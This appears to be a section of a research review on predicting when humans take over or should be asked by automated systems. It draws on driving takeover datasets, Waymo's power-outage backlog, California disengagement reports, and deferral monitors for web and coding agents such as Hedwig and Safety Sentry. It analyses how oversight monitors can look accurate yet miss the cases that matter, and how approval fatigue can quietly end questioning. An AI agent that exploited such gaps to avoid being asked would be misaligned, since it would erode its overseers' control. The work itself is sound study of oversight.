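Wang and Zhou assembled a much larger collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings come from openpilot, an open-source driving system that either controlled the car or logged what the factory system did. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the switch-off.

In 60% of the clips, the driver was about to turn (25%), stop at a traffic light or stop sign (19%), or change lanes (16%). These were manoeuvres that the assistance does not do or that the driver chose to do by hand. In another 38%, the car continued in its lane. The rest were unclear. These shares are approximate, because when team members labelled 325 clips again without seeing the first labels, they agreed with those labels on 79%.

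A routine takeover can still be needed. If the driver-assistance system can't recognise a red light, the driver's braking may prevent a crash. But stopping at a red light is also ordinary, and a map of traffic lights would predict it better than a measure of danger would.

Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 11 km/h for dangerous cases and reviewed 749 that met at least one of nine criteria, such as braking harder than 5 m/s². Several criteria select the most extreme 2% of cases by design, so 749 out of 5,781 is not an estimate of how often takeovers are dangerous. One criterion with a fixed limit gives a better idea. Of the 3,662 takeovers with a usable measurement of the car ahead, 142 (4%) reached a point where the two cars would have collided within two seconds if neither had changed speed.

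The most common situation was a rapid approach to a car in front, which accounted for 323 of the 749 cases. In 97 of these, the video showed a car that was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. A takeover predictor that relied on the same signals could not detect the reason the driver was about to brake.

In the road study by Schwager and colleagues, 17 Porsche employees each commuted for a week with a Level 1 system, which controls speed while the driver steers. They intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours. With each driver weighted equally, the drivers attributed 53.7% of interventions to personal preference, 27.7% to traffic that the system was not built to handle, such as giving way, and 12.3% to wrong data, such as an undetected car or a false speed limit.

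The most common preference, behind about a quarter of all interventions, was for a different speed on a straight road. In 85% of these cases, or about a fifth of all interventions, the driver wanted to exceed the speed limit, which the system always obeys. A gate that used a predictor trained on these interventions would pause for the driver's decision because the car was obeying the speed limit, even if the predictor were perfectly calibrated.

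Preferences also varied from driver to driver. Two of the 17 never set the speed above the limit, and six made more than 80% of the interventions that delayed slowing down for a lower limit ahead. A model of the average driver would predict too many of these interventions for most drivers and too few for those six.

The base rate depends heavily on what counts as a takeover. The Porsche drivers intervened about 36 times per hour, mostly on rural roads and in towns, but that figure includes every press of a pedal and every change of the speed setting. Yang and colleagues found about one takeover per hour, almost all on major roads. They counted only complete switch-offs with at least ten seconds of assisted driving before and ten seconds of manual driving after. Probabilities calibrated on one definition would be useless for the other.

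### Separating preference from other reasons

If software could recognise which takeovers express a preference, a designer could train one predictor on those and another on the rest. Schwager (2026), in *Optimization and Personalization of Assisted Driving Functions based on Implicit Driver Feedback*, tested this kind of recognition on 3,195 pedal presses from the road study. The task was to identify the 1,906 presses that a self-adjusting speed control should learn from; it should ignore the rest. Those 1,906 are mostly preferences but also include corrections of false speed limits. The presses to ignore include braking for traffic.

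The best classifier reached an F1 of 92.1%, averaged over the two groups in proportion to their size. Always choosing the larger group gives 44.6%. A more informative baseline, which labels every press of the accelerator a preference and every press of the brake something else, reaches 75.1%.

The classifier did worst on braking, where the distinction matters most. It recognised more than 90% of the accelerator presses in each category it should learn from, but only 50% to 75% of the corresponding brake presses. For example, it often mistook drivers who wanted to take a turn more slowly for drivers who braked for traffic at the turn. It also made the opposite error, putting 11% of cases of braking for traffic at turns, and 16% of those in a broader category of traffic braking, into the group to learn from. A designer who used it to remove preferences from the training data would therefore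 also lose some needed takeovers.

These results come from classifying interventions after they happened. The best classifier used signals from ten seconds before each intervention to ten seconds after it, and by then the driver's behaviour has revealed much about the reason. The test also split the data to balance the types of intervention between the training and test sets, so the same driver on the same commute could appear in both.

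Once a system can recognise preferences, it can adapt to them without asking. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio et al., 2026) tested such a system with 43 people in a driving simulator. After each drive along a 4.5 km route, an algorithm adjusted the speed for the next drive. It moved each pedal intervention up to three seconds earlier, because people react late, and averaged the resulting speed with the original, because they tend to overcorrect. It copied changes to the speed setting unchanged.

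The share of driving time under any kind of intervention fell from 54.7% to 23.0%. Part of this drop comes from how interventions were counted. A higher speed setting counted as an intervention while it was active, but stopped counting once the adaptive system had adopted it. Pedal interventions don't have this problem, and their share fell from 22.3% to 12.0%. Everyone drove the ordinary system first, so practice may also have contributed to the drop.

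Drivers were more satisfied with the adapted speeds, rating them 4.14 out of 5 compared with 3.06 without adaptation. The study did not test whether the driving became safer. The route contained only situations that the system could handle, and the system learned from every intervention, including accidental ones. It could also exceed the speed limit on its display because the driver had done so before. The fall in takeovers therefore shows that the car behaved more as its driver would, but it may have moved further from how she should drive.

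### Predicting the system's errors

Another approach is to predict the car's mistakes. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained one network to steer and choose a speed from camera images, and a second to predict when the first would fail. They split about 150,000 driving sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts, one to train each network and one to test both. The failure predictor needed separate training data because the driving network would make unusually few errors on its own.

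A failure meant that the network's output would differ from the human driver's by more than a set amount at some point in the next two seconds. The strictest setting allowed differences of 5 degrees in steering-wheel angle and 2 km/h in speed, and the loosest allowed 10 degrees and 5 km/h. The predictor handed control to a human in the scenes it rated most likely to produce a failure. As a baseline, a second system handed over control at regular intervals for the same total time.

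With the human driving 25% of the time, the predictor's "safety gain" over the baseline was 19% at the strictest setting and 154% at the loosest. If this figure compares the failures that remain, then at the loosest setting regular handovers would leave 75% of the failures and the predictor would leave about 30%, a ratio of 2.5. The predictor also did better than a method that handed over when the driving network was uncertain, which is consistent with the weak results for uncertainty in the simulated driving tests.

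The two-second window is a maximum, since a failure could begin immediately. Many of these failures would not have required a takeover. The driving network did not know the destination, so at a junction it might go straight where the human turned. Hecker and colleagues count this as a failure, although both choices could be safe. They compared the network with recordings of people doing all the driving, so the data contain no takeovers.

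Kuhn and colleagues predicted actual disengagements, first from the vehicle's state and the number of objects it had detected, and later from the series of paths it had planned. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) say that both methods treat the driving system as a black box, and ask whether examining its internal workings would help.

VAD is a neural network that turns camera images into a planned path for the next three seconds. Two monitors had to predict when this path would deviate from a human driver's by more than two metres on average. One monitor received 512 numbers from inside the network. The other received only 24, describing the car's motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned path.

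| Error to predict | AUC, internal data | AUC, motion, command and path | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average deviation above 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Contact with the road's edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Less than 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

Guessing would again give an AUC of 0.5. The result in the first row could be partly circular, because the planned path also defines the error. The other two rows provide a check, because their errors depend on the position of the road's edge or of other road users. The simpler monitor never receives those positions, but it still did as well or better. Adding the internal data produced no statistically reliable improvement.

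Under a broader definition of error that also includes predicted collisions, errors occurred in 31.4% of all cases. If the monitor rejected the riskiest 20%, the error rate among the remaining cases fell to 20.0% with the internal data, 17.1% with the simpler data, and 17.6% with both.

A high AUC can still be misleading. For errors in the direction of travel, the command alone gave an AUC of 0.795, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On strongly curved paths, every monitor did little better than chance. The monitors' scores reflected the difficulty of turns in general and hardly separated good turns from bad ones. A takeover predictor for a coding agent could look accurate in the same way if it learned that people often interrupt delete commands but not which deletions they object to.

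Advani and colleagues tested two driving-related networks with fairly simple monitors, so a better method might still extract something useful from the internal data. For now, their result makes an independent predictor more practical, since its builder may not need access to the planner's internals. But their labels are planning errors in recorded scenes, where nobody was supervising the planner or deciding whether to take over.

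### How early an alarm can come

Wang and Zhou tried to predict when drivers switch the assistance off. Their measure is based on looming, which is the speed at which a car closes in on the one ahead divided by the distance between them. At a closing speed of 5 m/s and a distance of 50 m, looming is 0.1 per second, and a collision is ten seconds away.

They first fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over. For any moment, they could then start this simulated driver from the car's position one second earlier and compare its looming with the assisted car's. If the simulated driver would have reduced looming to 0.09 while the assisted car is at 0.11, the excess is 0.02. Each additional 0.01 of excess was associated with about 20% higher odds of a switch-off in the next quarter of a second. The measure is easy to interpret but added little to a model that already included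 speed and looming, raising the AUC from 0.756 to 0.765.

The alarm test used 308 switch-offs and 1,268 comparison episodes in which a car also approached the one ahead but the assistance stayed on. The researchers tested the model on drivers who were not in its training data.

| False alarms in comparison episodes | Switch-offs detected | Detected at least 1 second early | Median warning when detected |
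|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 33% | 20% | 1.0 s |
| 5.3% | 48% | 29% | 1.25 s |
| 11.6% | 58% | 38% | 1.25 s |

At the middle setting, the model gave 148 correct alarms and 67 false ones, a precision of 69%. But that figure depends on how many comparison episodes the researchers chose to include. If only one approach in a hundred on real roads led to a switch-off, then in 1,000 approaches the same model would detect about 5 of the 10 switch-offs and give about 52 false alarms, a precision of around 8%. Wang and Zhou point out that estimating false alarms per hour would require continuous recordings, which their clips do not provide.

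The 1.25-second warning is also shorter than many drivers need to respond to a takeover request, so the car could use that time better by starting to brake.

The danger can also continue after the driver steps in. In 66% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing in on the one ahead at switch-off, it came closer to a collision in the next five seconds than in the previous five. A gate trained to predict the switch-off would therefore be predicting a moment when the situation is often still getting worse.

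### Counting takeovers in California

California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements and miles driven to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles each year, and the figures were public. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or if safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Takeovers for comfort or convenience didn't count. This definition was close to that of a needed takeover, but each company decided which of its cases met it.

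Journalists and investors often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. Suppose two companies each test identical cars for 10,000 miles, and each company's test drivers take over 40 times. If one company reports all 40 takeovers, its figure is 250 miles per disengagement. If the other reviews its takeovers and reports only the 4 it judges were necessary for safety, its figure is 2,500. Some of these reviews rely on a simulation of what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

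Easy routes improved the ratio too, because drivers take over less often on an empty suburban road than in a city centre. Telling test drivers to wait longer before stepping in also improved it, but this makes the test more dangerous. The incentive is the same as for an agent that loses points for each takeover.

The count also left out the miles of commercial robotaxi services, because it covered only testing. Nor did it include cases where a driverless car stopped and asked a remote employee for advice, as long as the car's self-driving mode stayed on. The revised rules the department proposed in April 2025 would replace the annual disengagement report with reports on other events, including system failures that affect the driving, hard braking and vehicles immobilised on the road. A company has less room to interpret whether a car is immobilised than whether a takeover was necessary.

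### When the vehicle asks for help

Robotaxis carry no driver who could take over, so the car has to detect when it needs a human. According to LexisNexis, Waymo's robotaxi service employs "fleet response" agents who answer questions from the car's software about particular situations. The car stops or slows down, sends a question and waits, which is nearly the same way a coding agent defers.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers at once and darkened the traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

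Three days later, Waymo explained the events in a post quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions successfully that day. However, the power cut caused "a concentrated spike in these requests" and a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. The 7,000 figure includes only successful crossings, so it does not measure how often cars requested checks or how long they waited.

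An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose ten employees each need one minute per question, so together they can answer 600 an hour. On a normal day, 100 questions arrive an hour and the employees are mostly idle. During a power cut, 900 arrive an hour. After the first hour, 300 questions are waiting, and a new question will wait half an hour. Each car may have correctly estimated its own need for help, but the requests were not independent because all the cars encountered the same problem at once.

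Each new question also delays the others, which makes a pause more disruptive, as the theory of a shared overseer predicts. When waits are short, a confirmation check at a dark junction might be sensible even for a car with very high confidence that it can cross. With a half-hour wait, the same check can block a street, and Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. The gate would therefore need the current waiting time as an input.

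Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". On this view, the cars behaved normally by stopping and requesting help when uncertain, but the company had not prepared for so many to do so at once. Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

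Waymo said it would improve how its software handles power cuts, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Better software can reduce the number of questions cars send to remote staff, and more staff can answer them faster, but neither is enough if the questions can't get through. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile phone networks, and warns of what could happen if hundreds of cars lost contact with remote staff during a flood or a fire. A car that depends on an answer therefore also needs a way to get out of the road safely without one.

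## Predicting interventions in recorded sessions of web and coding agents

A web agent can usually wait for its user without obstructing anyone, and its browser can log what both of them do. These logs record when people chose to take over during ordinary tasks, so they are the most direct data for training a takeover predictor for software agents.

### Four styles of supervision

Guo and colleagues trained their web-agent predictor on CowCorpus, a dataset of 400 sessions containing more than 4,200 actions. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each completed 20 tasks with CowPilot, a browser extension in which GPT-4o proposes an action, such as clicking a button, and highlights it on the page. The user can let the action go ahead, pause the agent or take over. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose another ten themselves. Participants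 could try a task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit, so the dataset may contain too few sessions that went badly.

People often stepped in to correct a mistake or to free an agent stuck in a loop. Sometimes they had not stated a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, and realized this only when the agent began to choose. They also helped with parts of a page that the agent could not operate, such as captchas. A takeover at a captcha can be predicted from what is on the page, without estimating whether the agent is about to make a mistake.

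The researchers measured how often each person stepped in, how late in the task they stepped in, how many steps they took compared with the agent, and whether they gave control back. They then used a clustering algorithm, set to produce four groups, to sort the 20 people by these measures.

| Style | How often the user steps in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely | No clear pattern | The agent completes most tasks alone |
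| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | User and agent alternate |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The user consistently returns control |
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | The user tends to keep control |

The predictor receives the task history, a screenshot, a text description of the page's elements, and the agent's proposed action. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer with one of two tokens, one for asking the user and one for continuing. The probability of the first token could serve as p in the c/L rule, but they evaluated only which token the model chose and report no measure of calibration.

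Training and testing both excluded the hands-off users because these users never stepped in. Excluding them raises the base rate of intervention above the rate among all users, and the test can't measure how often the predictor would disturb people who don't want to be asked.

### Eight takeovers out of 37

Users intervened at 37 of the 251 steps in the test set. The counts in this table follow from the precision and recall that Guo and colleagues report.

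| Policy | Times it asks | Takeovers caught | Accuracy | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 85.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 251 | 37 | 14.7% | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B, fine-tuned | 16 | 8 | 85.3% | 0.302 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning and two examples | 95 | 21 | 64.1% | 0.318 | 0.243 |

The fine-tuned Gemma model has the best timing score, but it is only as accurate as never asking, because its eight needless questions offset its eight correct ones. Its F1 is only slightly higher than that of always asking, and would have fallen below it, to 0.235, if the model had caught two fewer takeovers. Gemini, with no training on these sessions, has a slightly higher F1 than Gemma.

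The paper's main result is that fine-tuning raised the models' prediction accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. The original Gemma model scored 23.9% because it asked at about 220 of the 251 steps. Much of the improvement therefore came from learning to ask rarely, and a rule that never asks does just as well on this measure.

The timing score is meant to reward asking at the right moment. For each takeover it is

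σ(I − 0.2 · Σ d²) / σ(1), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here I is 1 if the model asks at the step where the user stepped in and 0 otherwise, and d is how many steps too early each false alarm came. A correct question with no false alarms scores 1. A false alarm one step before it lowers the score to 0.94, and a false alarm four steps before it lowers the score to 0.14. False alarms after the last takeover of a session don't count. The formula would give a model that never asks a score of 0.68, but Guo and colleagues give it 0, so they must have treated this case separately.

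None of these measures shows whether the predictor saves the user time. With the earlier figures of 2 minutes for a pause and 30 for a missed takeover, always asking loses 502 minutes over the test set, compared with 670 for Gemini, 902 for Gemma and 1,110 for never asking. Web tasks usually take less time to repeat. The standard tasks in CowCorpus took 117 seconds on average. If a missed takeover means starting one of them again, always asking loses the least time when a pause takes less than 12 seconds, Gemini when it takes 12 to 19, Gemma when it takes 19 to 58, and never asking when it takes longer. A predictor of this quality can be useful for small mistakes, such as a wrong search filter, but a gate that relied on it to protect shared branches would miss most takeovers.

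Guo and colleagues also trained a separate model for each style of supervision. Each model did best on its own group, except on the takeover group, where the model for hands-on users did best. The takeover group had supplied only 11 takeovers for training, compared with 37 from the hands-on users. People who seldom intervene provide little training data, even if their few interventions matter.

### What users thought of fewer questions

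Guo and colleagues then built their predictors into an agent called PlowPilot, which asks the user only when it predicts a takeover. They invited the 20 original participants to try it, and four did. They also recruited 12 people who had used neither PlowPilot nor CowPilot. The 16 participants rated PlowPilot on six seven-point scales, including their sense of control and whether the agent followed their preferences. On average, their ratings were 36.8% higher than the original participants' ratings of CowPilot. For saving time, for example, PlowPilot scored 5.25 and CowPilot 4.05.

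Guo and colleagues did not randomly assign participants to the two systems, and 12 of the 16 had never used the system being compared with PlowPilot. They found no significant difference between these newcomers and the four returning participants, but a test on groups this small could miss a large difference. For two of the six scales, they report only that the p-value was above 0.01, so those differences may have been significant at the usual 5% level.

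Guo and colleagues attribute the higher ratings entirely to the prediction of interventions, since the underlying agent stayed the same. But PlowPilot also spares users from watching every step, and they may have liked this regardless of when it asked. Testing a version that asked just as rarely, but at random moments, would separate the two explanations. Even then, satisfied users might be overlooking mistakes they would have caught while watching.

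### Complaints come after the mistake

Researchers now have far more data on coding agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions, covered 707 code repositories by September 2026. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions from an earlier version of SWE-chat and from chat histories that developers published on GitHub.

*SWE-chat* sorts users' pushback into corrections, in which the user redirects the agent or adds information; rejections, in which the user refuses or undoes its work; and failure reports, in which the user says the result is broken. In one session, an agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation even though the user had corrected it. A predictor trained on such sessions could learn when users complain, but a gate has to act before the agent takes the step they would complain about.

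An agent's decisive error can come long before any visible failure. *Learning When and How to Intervene* cites an analysis of 1,184 failed runs of command-line agents. Half of the runs contained their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond rescue by about step 12, while the first visible failure came at around step 16. If users had objected only once something visibly failed, a predictor trained on their objections would have learned to trigger deferral about nine steps too late. Training a predictor to trigger it in time requires someone to trace each failure back to the step where an intervention would have helped, and people may disagree about which step that was.

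### Three annotators, one session

*The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested whether people agree on when to interrupt a coding agent. Three annotators independently read the same session, in which an agent took 56 actions to fix a bug in an astronomy library. Following the same written instructions, they marked each action where the agent should pause, reflect on its approach or clarify something.

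The annotators marked 8, 6 and 15 actions. They never all chose the same one, and only six actions were marked by even two of them. Modgil measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − D_o/D_e,

where D_o is the observed rate of disagreement and D_e is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. In this session, α = 1 − 0.2738/0.2874 = 0.047, so the annotators agreed barely more than if they had scattered their marks at random. A common minimum for tentative conclusions is 0.667.

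Modgil also gave the annotators' task to language models. The smallest, GPT-5.4-mini, never called for an intervention. Modgil reports F1 scores of about 0.17 to 0.40 for the larger models, but the paper's results table lists scores from 0.087 to 0.222. Each score is based on only one or two true positives, and one fell from 0.545 to 0.222 when Modgil repeated the test. Modgil scored the models against one annotator's marks. If we score the annotators against each other in the same way, ignoring the type of intervention, the three pairs have F1 scores of 0.43, 0.26 and 0. A model's low score is therefore weak evidence that it judges worse than a person.

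The "saturation trap" in the title concerns a different method. Modgil used software that estimated how frustrated a human developer would be in the agent's place and raised an alarm when the estimate was high. In five sessions, the estimate rose above the threshold and stayed there, so the software raised alarms at 39% to 83% of all actions. Modgil first attributed this to the agents accumulating frustration faster than it faded. An erratum in the paper's second version withdraws that explanation because the part of the software that should have made frustration fade never ran, and none of its rules could register a recovery. The alarm rates still describe what the software did, and the agreement figures are unaffected because the annotators did not use the software.

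One session and three people are too few to estimate how much overseers disagree in general. The instructions may also have been unclear. One annotator first marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification and had to start again after a new briefing. But if agreement is similarly low elsewhere, it matters a great deal whether a predictor's input identifies the overseer whose takeovers it is meant to predict.

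Suppose one of Modgil's three annotators is on duty, each with equal probability, and the agent isn't told which. Of the 56 actions, 33 were marked by no annotator, 17 by exactly one and 6 by exactly two, so the calibrated probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 2/3. A gate with a threshold of 6.7% would pause at all 23 actions that anyone had marked. For the annotator who marked only six actions, 17 of those pauses would be needless. A predictor given the annotator's identity could in principle pause at exactly the 6, 8 or 15 actions that annotator had marked.

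How closely a predictor could match people's interventions depends on how consistent each person is. If an annotator would mark different actions on a second reading, even a predictor trained only on that person's labels would have to give intermediate probabilities. Researchers could test this consistency by having the same people label the same session twice, some weeks apart.

Disagreement matters less if the aim is to predict when a takeover is needed. Three people may disagree about whether to interrupt an agent that is about to delete a branch, but they can check afterwards whether the deletion destroyed anyone's work, and the result doesn't depend on who was watching.

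### Predicting one person's permissions

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether a model can learn an individual's decisions. They recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each request, such as booking a flight, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular items of data with a tool. They could tell it to always share an item, never share it, share it this time but ask again, or withhold it this time but ask again.

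The model combines a language model, which receives the person's background and past decisions, with a second method that finds people who have made similar choices and adds what they decided. In a test on 7,563 decisions by 181 people, the combination was right 85.1% of the time, whereas always sharing would have been right 69.3% of the time.

The model was right 66.9% of the time without past decisions, slightly less often than if it had always shared. Adding decisions from one to four earlier requests raised its accuracy to 77.7%. This supports building a predictor around one known overseer, at least for people who had given clear instructions.

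The test includes only such people and instructions. Wu and colleagues dropped every answer in which a participant wanted the assistant to ask again, which on average made up more than half of all answers. The 85.1% therefore applies to decisions that people were willing to settle in advance. The dropped answers would have been at least as useful for a deferral gate, because in them people said directly that they wanted to be asked.

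At a confidence threshold of 0.91, the model decided only 25.9% of requests, leaving the rest to the user, and was right on 94.4% of those it decided. This is one point on a risk–coverage curve, and the method based on similar people, used alone, did better on both measures, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests.

Accuracy also varied with the kind of data, from 100% for fitness goals to 59.1% for payment details. With payment details, the model mostly erred by withholding information that people were willing to share. This is safer than sharing information they wanted withheld, but it would still interrupt or block many purchases.

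A correct prediction can also reproduce a person's mistake. In a quarter of the permission questions, Wu and colleagues had the assistant request data that the task did not require. Participants had separately picked out the data they thought each task needed. When they wrongly believed that an item was necessary, and the assistant presented it as necessary, they shared it 78.2% of the time. When they had recognised that an item was unnecessary, they shared it about 38% of the time. A gate based on perfect predictions of their decisions would therefore let the assistant share, without asking, most of the unnecessary data that they had mistaken for necessary.

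### Learning from a developer's approvals

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) applies a similar idea to a coding agent that keeps learning while it works. Hedwig describes each proposed action by 13 features, including the size of the change, how much code it affects, how often the developer has refused similar changes, and the language model's self-reported confidence. It combines these into a score using logistic regression, and updates the weights whenever the developer approves or refuses an action.

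In the demonstration, Hedwig lets actions that score above 0.90 go ahead silently. Those between 0.20 and 0.90 also go ahead but appear in a summary, and Hedwig asks the developer only about those below 0.20. Fixed rules, such as never writing to a certain folder, take priority over the score. Shukla and colleagues do not show that the score is a calibrated probability of approval. If it were, Hedwig would let an action through when the developer had a 75% chance of refusing it. By the c/L rule, asking only when the chance of refusal is above 80% makes sense if a pause does four fifths as much harm as a missed takeover, which is plausible for renaming a variable but not for deleting a branch.

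Hedwig has not been tested with real developers. Shukla and colleagues trained it on 20 invented decisions by a cautious developer and 20 by a permissive one, then had it make 11 changes to a small program for each developer. A language model labeled four of the changes as ones the cautious developer would want to review. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, given the same preferences in written instructions, asked about only two of the four. For the permissive developer, who would not have wanted any questions, Claude Code asked none and Hedwig asked four.

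These figures come from a single run and can't show that learning from past decisions works better than writing preferences down. The learned weight on risky kinds of change also raises doubt, because it moved in the opposite direction to what the developers' decisions would suggest. By the paper's definition, it moved towards approval for the cautious developer and away from approval for the permissive one.

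Approvals are also hard to interpret. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about how they handle an agent's requests. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it suited the task, and where the agent was running. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, and that refusing one action does not always mean rejecting the whole approach.

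Five approvals of changes to a file can lead Hedwig to ask less often before changing it again, even if the developer approved them without reading. She can revoke the permission, but she may not notice that she should if she has stopped reading the changes. Once Hedwig stops asking, she also can't give the refusal that would have corrected its score.

### Accurate warnings that make agents worse

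Predicting failure instead of the overseer's behaviour avoids the problem of careless approvals. But *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that acting on accurate predictions of failure can lower an agent's success rate.

A small language model, called a critic, was trained to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail. On new tasks it had an AUC of 0.94. When the critic put the probability of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or carried out the action and added a warning.

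Three agents answered HotPotQA questions, which require combining facts from several documents. MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% correctly without the critic and at most 38.5% with it. Qwen-3-8B fell from 57% to at most 54.7%, and GLM-4.7 did not improve.

To explain this, Vasudev and colleagues compare what interventions rescue with what they spoil. Let p be the share of tasks at which the agent fails on its own, r the share of those failures that become successes with the critic, and d the share of successes that become failures. The success rate changes by

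p · r − (1 − p) · d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

In a trial with 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time on its own. The critic rescued about 12% of these failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. At these rates, intervening should help an agent that fails more than 82% of the time (0.56/0.68), and the formula predicts a gain of about 4.5 percentage points for Qwen-3-8B. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best method raised the success rate by 2.8 points. If the same agent had failed only 43% of the time on its own, a critic with the same rescue and spoiling rates would have lowered its success rate by about 27 points.

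On HotPotQA, almost all the damage came from interventions at the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. After an interruption, the agent often abandoned that answer and began an unnecessary search, which led to further interruptions. With Qwen-3-8B, every threshold tested gave a lower success rate than leaving the agent alone.

Better predictions would have helped only a little. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that the three agents' success rates would have risen by 4 to 8 points if interventions had occurred only in runs that would otherwise have failed. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would have raised each agent's success rate more.

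This is also one of the few studies of agents to measure its predictor's calibration. The critic's predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 36 percentage points on average, depending on the agent, and by 13 to 15 points after a standard correction. Although the critic ranked runs well, its estimates of how likely each run was to fail were poor.

The interventions came from a program that had no new information about the task. A human who answers a question can supply information the agent lacks, which should raise r. Pausing before an action also leaves the agent's earlier work intact, so d could be much lower than it was here. But a hasty answer can send a good run in the wrong direction, and a designer can measure how often this happens only by comparing runs with and without the questions.

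*Learning When and How to Intervene* reports better results with a different kind of training. Its monitor, HiSentinel, is trained on recorded sessions to judge whether an intervention would have helped, not just whether the agent failed. During training, a larger model judges each step using a record of what happened afterwards, and the small monitor learns to make the same judgements without that record. HiSentinel also suggests a specific correction instead of only warning of failure. It increased the number of completed tasks by up to 14% on a set of 50 programming tasks and by up to 10% on a set of 100 tasks with missing information.

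These gains suggest that the paradox depends on how a system intervenes. They don't show that HiSentinel has learned the true benefit of each intervention, because every recorded step has only one continuation. Its labels are a language model's judgements of what would have helped, and people who reviewed the proposed interventions rejected about a quarter of them. HiSentinel found the exact step of the decisive error in only 9.8% of failed coding sessions from another source.

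### Executing, asking or refusing

Asking about a harmful action does not prevent it if the user approves everything. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) therefore lets its monitor carry out the proposed action, ask the user, or refuse. The monitor should ask when the action is acceptable in itself but the user's intention or the target is unclear, as with the request to clean up old branches. It should refuse when the action would be unacceptable whatever the user wanted.

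Safety Sentry is a small language model that gives each option a probability. If refusing has the highest, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)),

and executes the action if q is at least τ, a threshold that the operator sets. If the three probabilities are 50% for executing, 30% for asking and 20% for refusing, q is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The monitor then asks if τ is 0.68 but executes the action if τ is 0.60.

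Chen and colleagues trained it on actions in running copies of office software, including a code host, a ticketing system and a medical records system, and on examples from publicly available safety tests. Two language models labelled each action using a list of 14 patterns, and the researchers resolved cases where the models disagreed. The labels therefore reflect a written policy about what the agent should do, not what any user did.

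Safety Sentry chose the right option for 91.0% of 1,436 test actions. It asked in 5.1% of the cases where it should have acted, and acted in 5.0% of the cases where it should have asked. The best of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 72.7% of the time, but it had not been trained on this policy. In an email system that was not in Safety Sentry's training data, Safety Sentry scored 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%. Safety Sentry asked in 16.5% of the cases there where it should have acted.

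These scores are far higher than the CowCorpus predictor's, probably in large part because the prediction targets differ. A fixed list of patterns gives similar actions similar labels, while the 20 web users had different habits and sometimes missed mistakes. A monitor that follows a policy well can still ask when its user sees no need, or fail to ask when the user would have stepped in.

An operator can adapt the monitor by changing the threshold τ, without retraining it. Chen and colleagues chose τ for each service by minimising the sum of the rates of needless and missing questions, which gave 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. Their method weighs both errors equally, as F1 does. An operator who applied the c/L rule would instead set τ to 1 − c/L, or about 0.93 for a 2-minute pause and a 30-minute repair, provided that q was calibrated.

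Safety Sentry can also take a user's written preferences into account. The test used pairs of identical actions, where a short note about the user changed the right answer. For example, a cautious user might want to confirm every permanent change, while a permissive one might have approved a routine task in advance. Safety Sentry's accuracy was 88.4% without the notes and 87.0% with them, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 72.5% to 56.5%. Unlike Hedwig, which has to infer such preferences from past approvals, Safety Sentry depends on someone stating them correctly.

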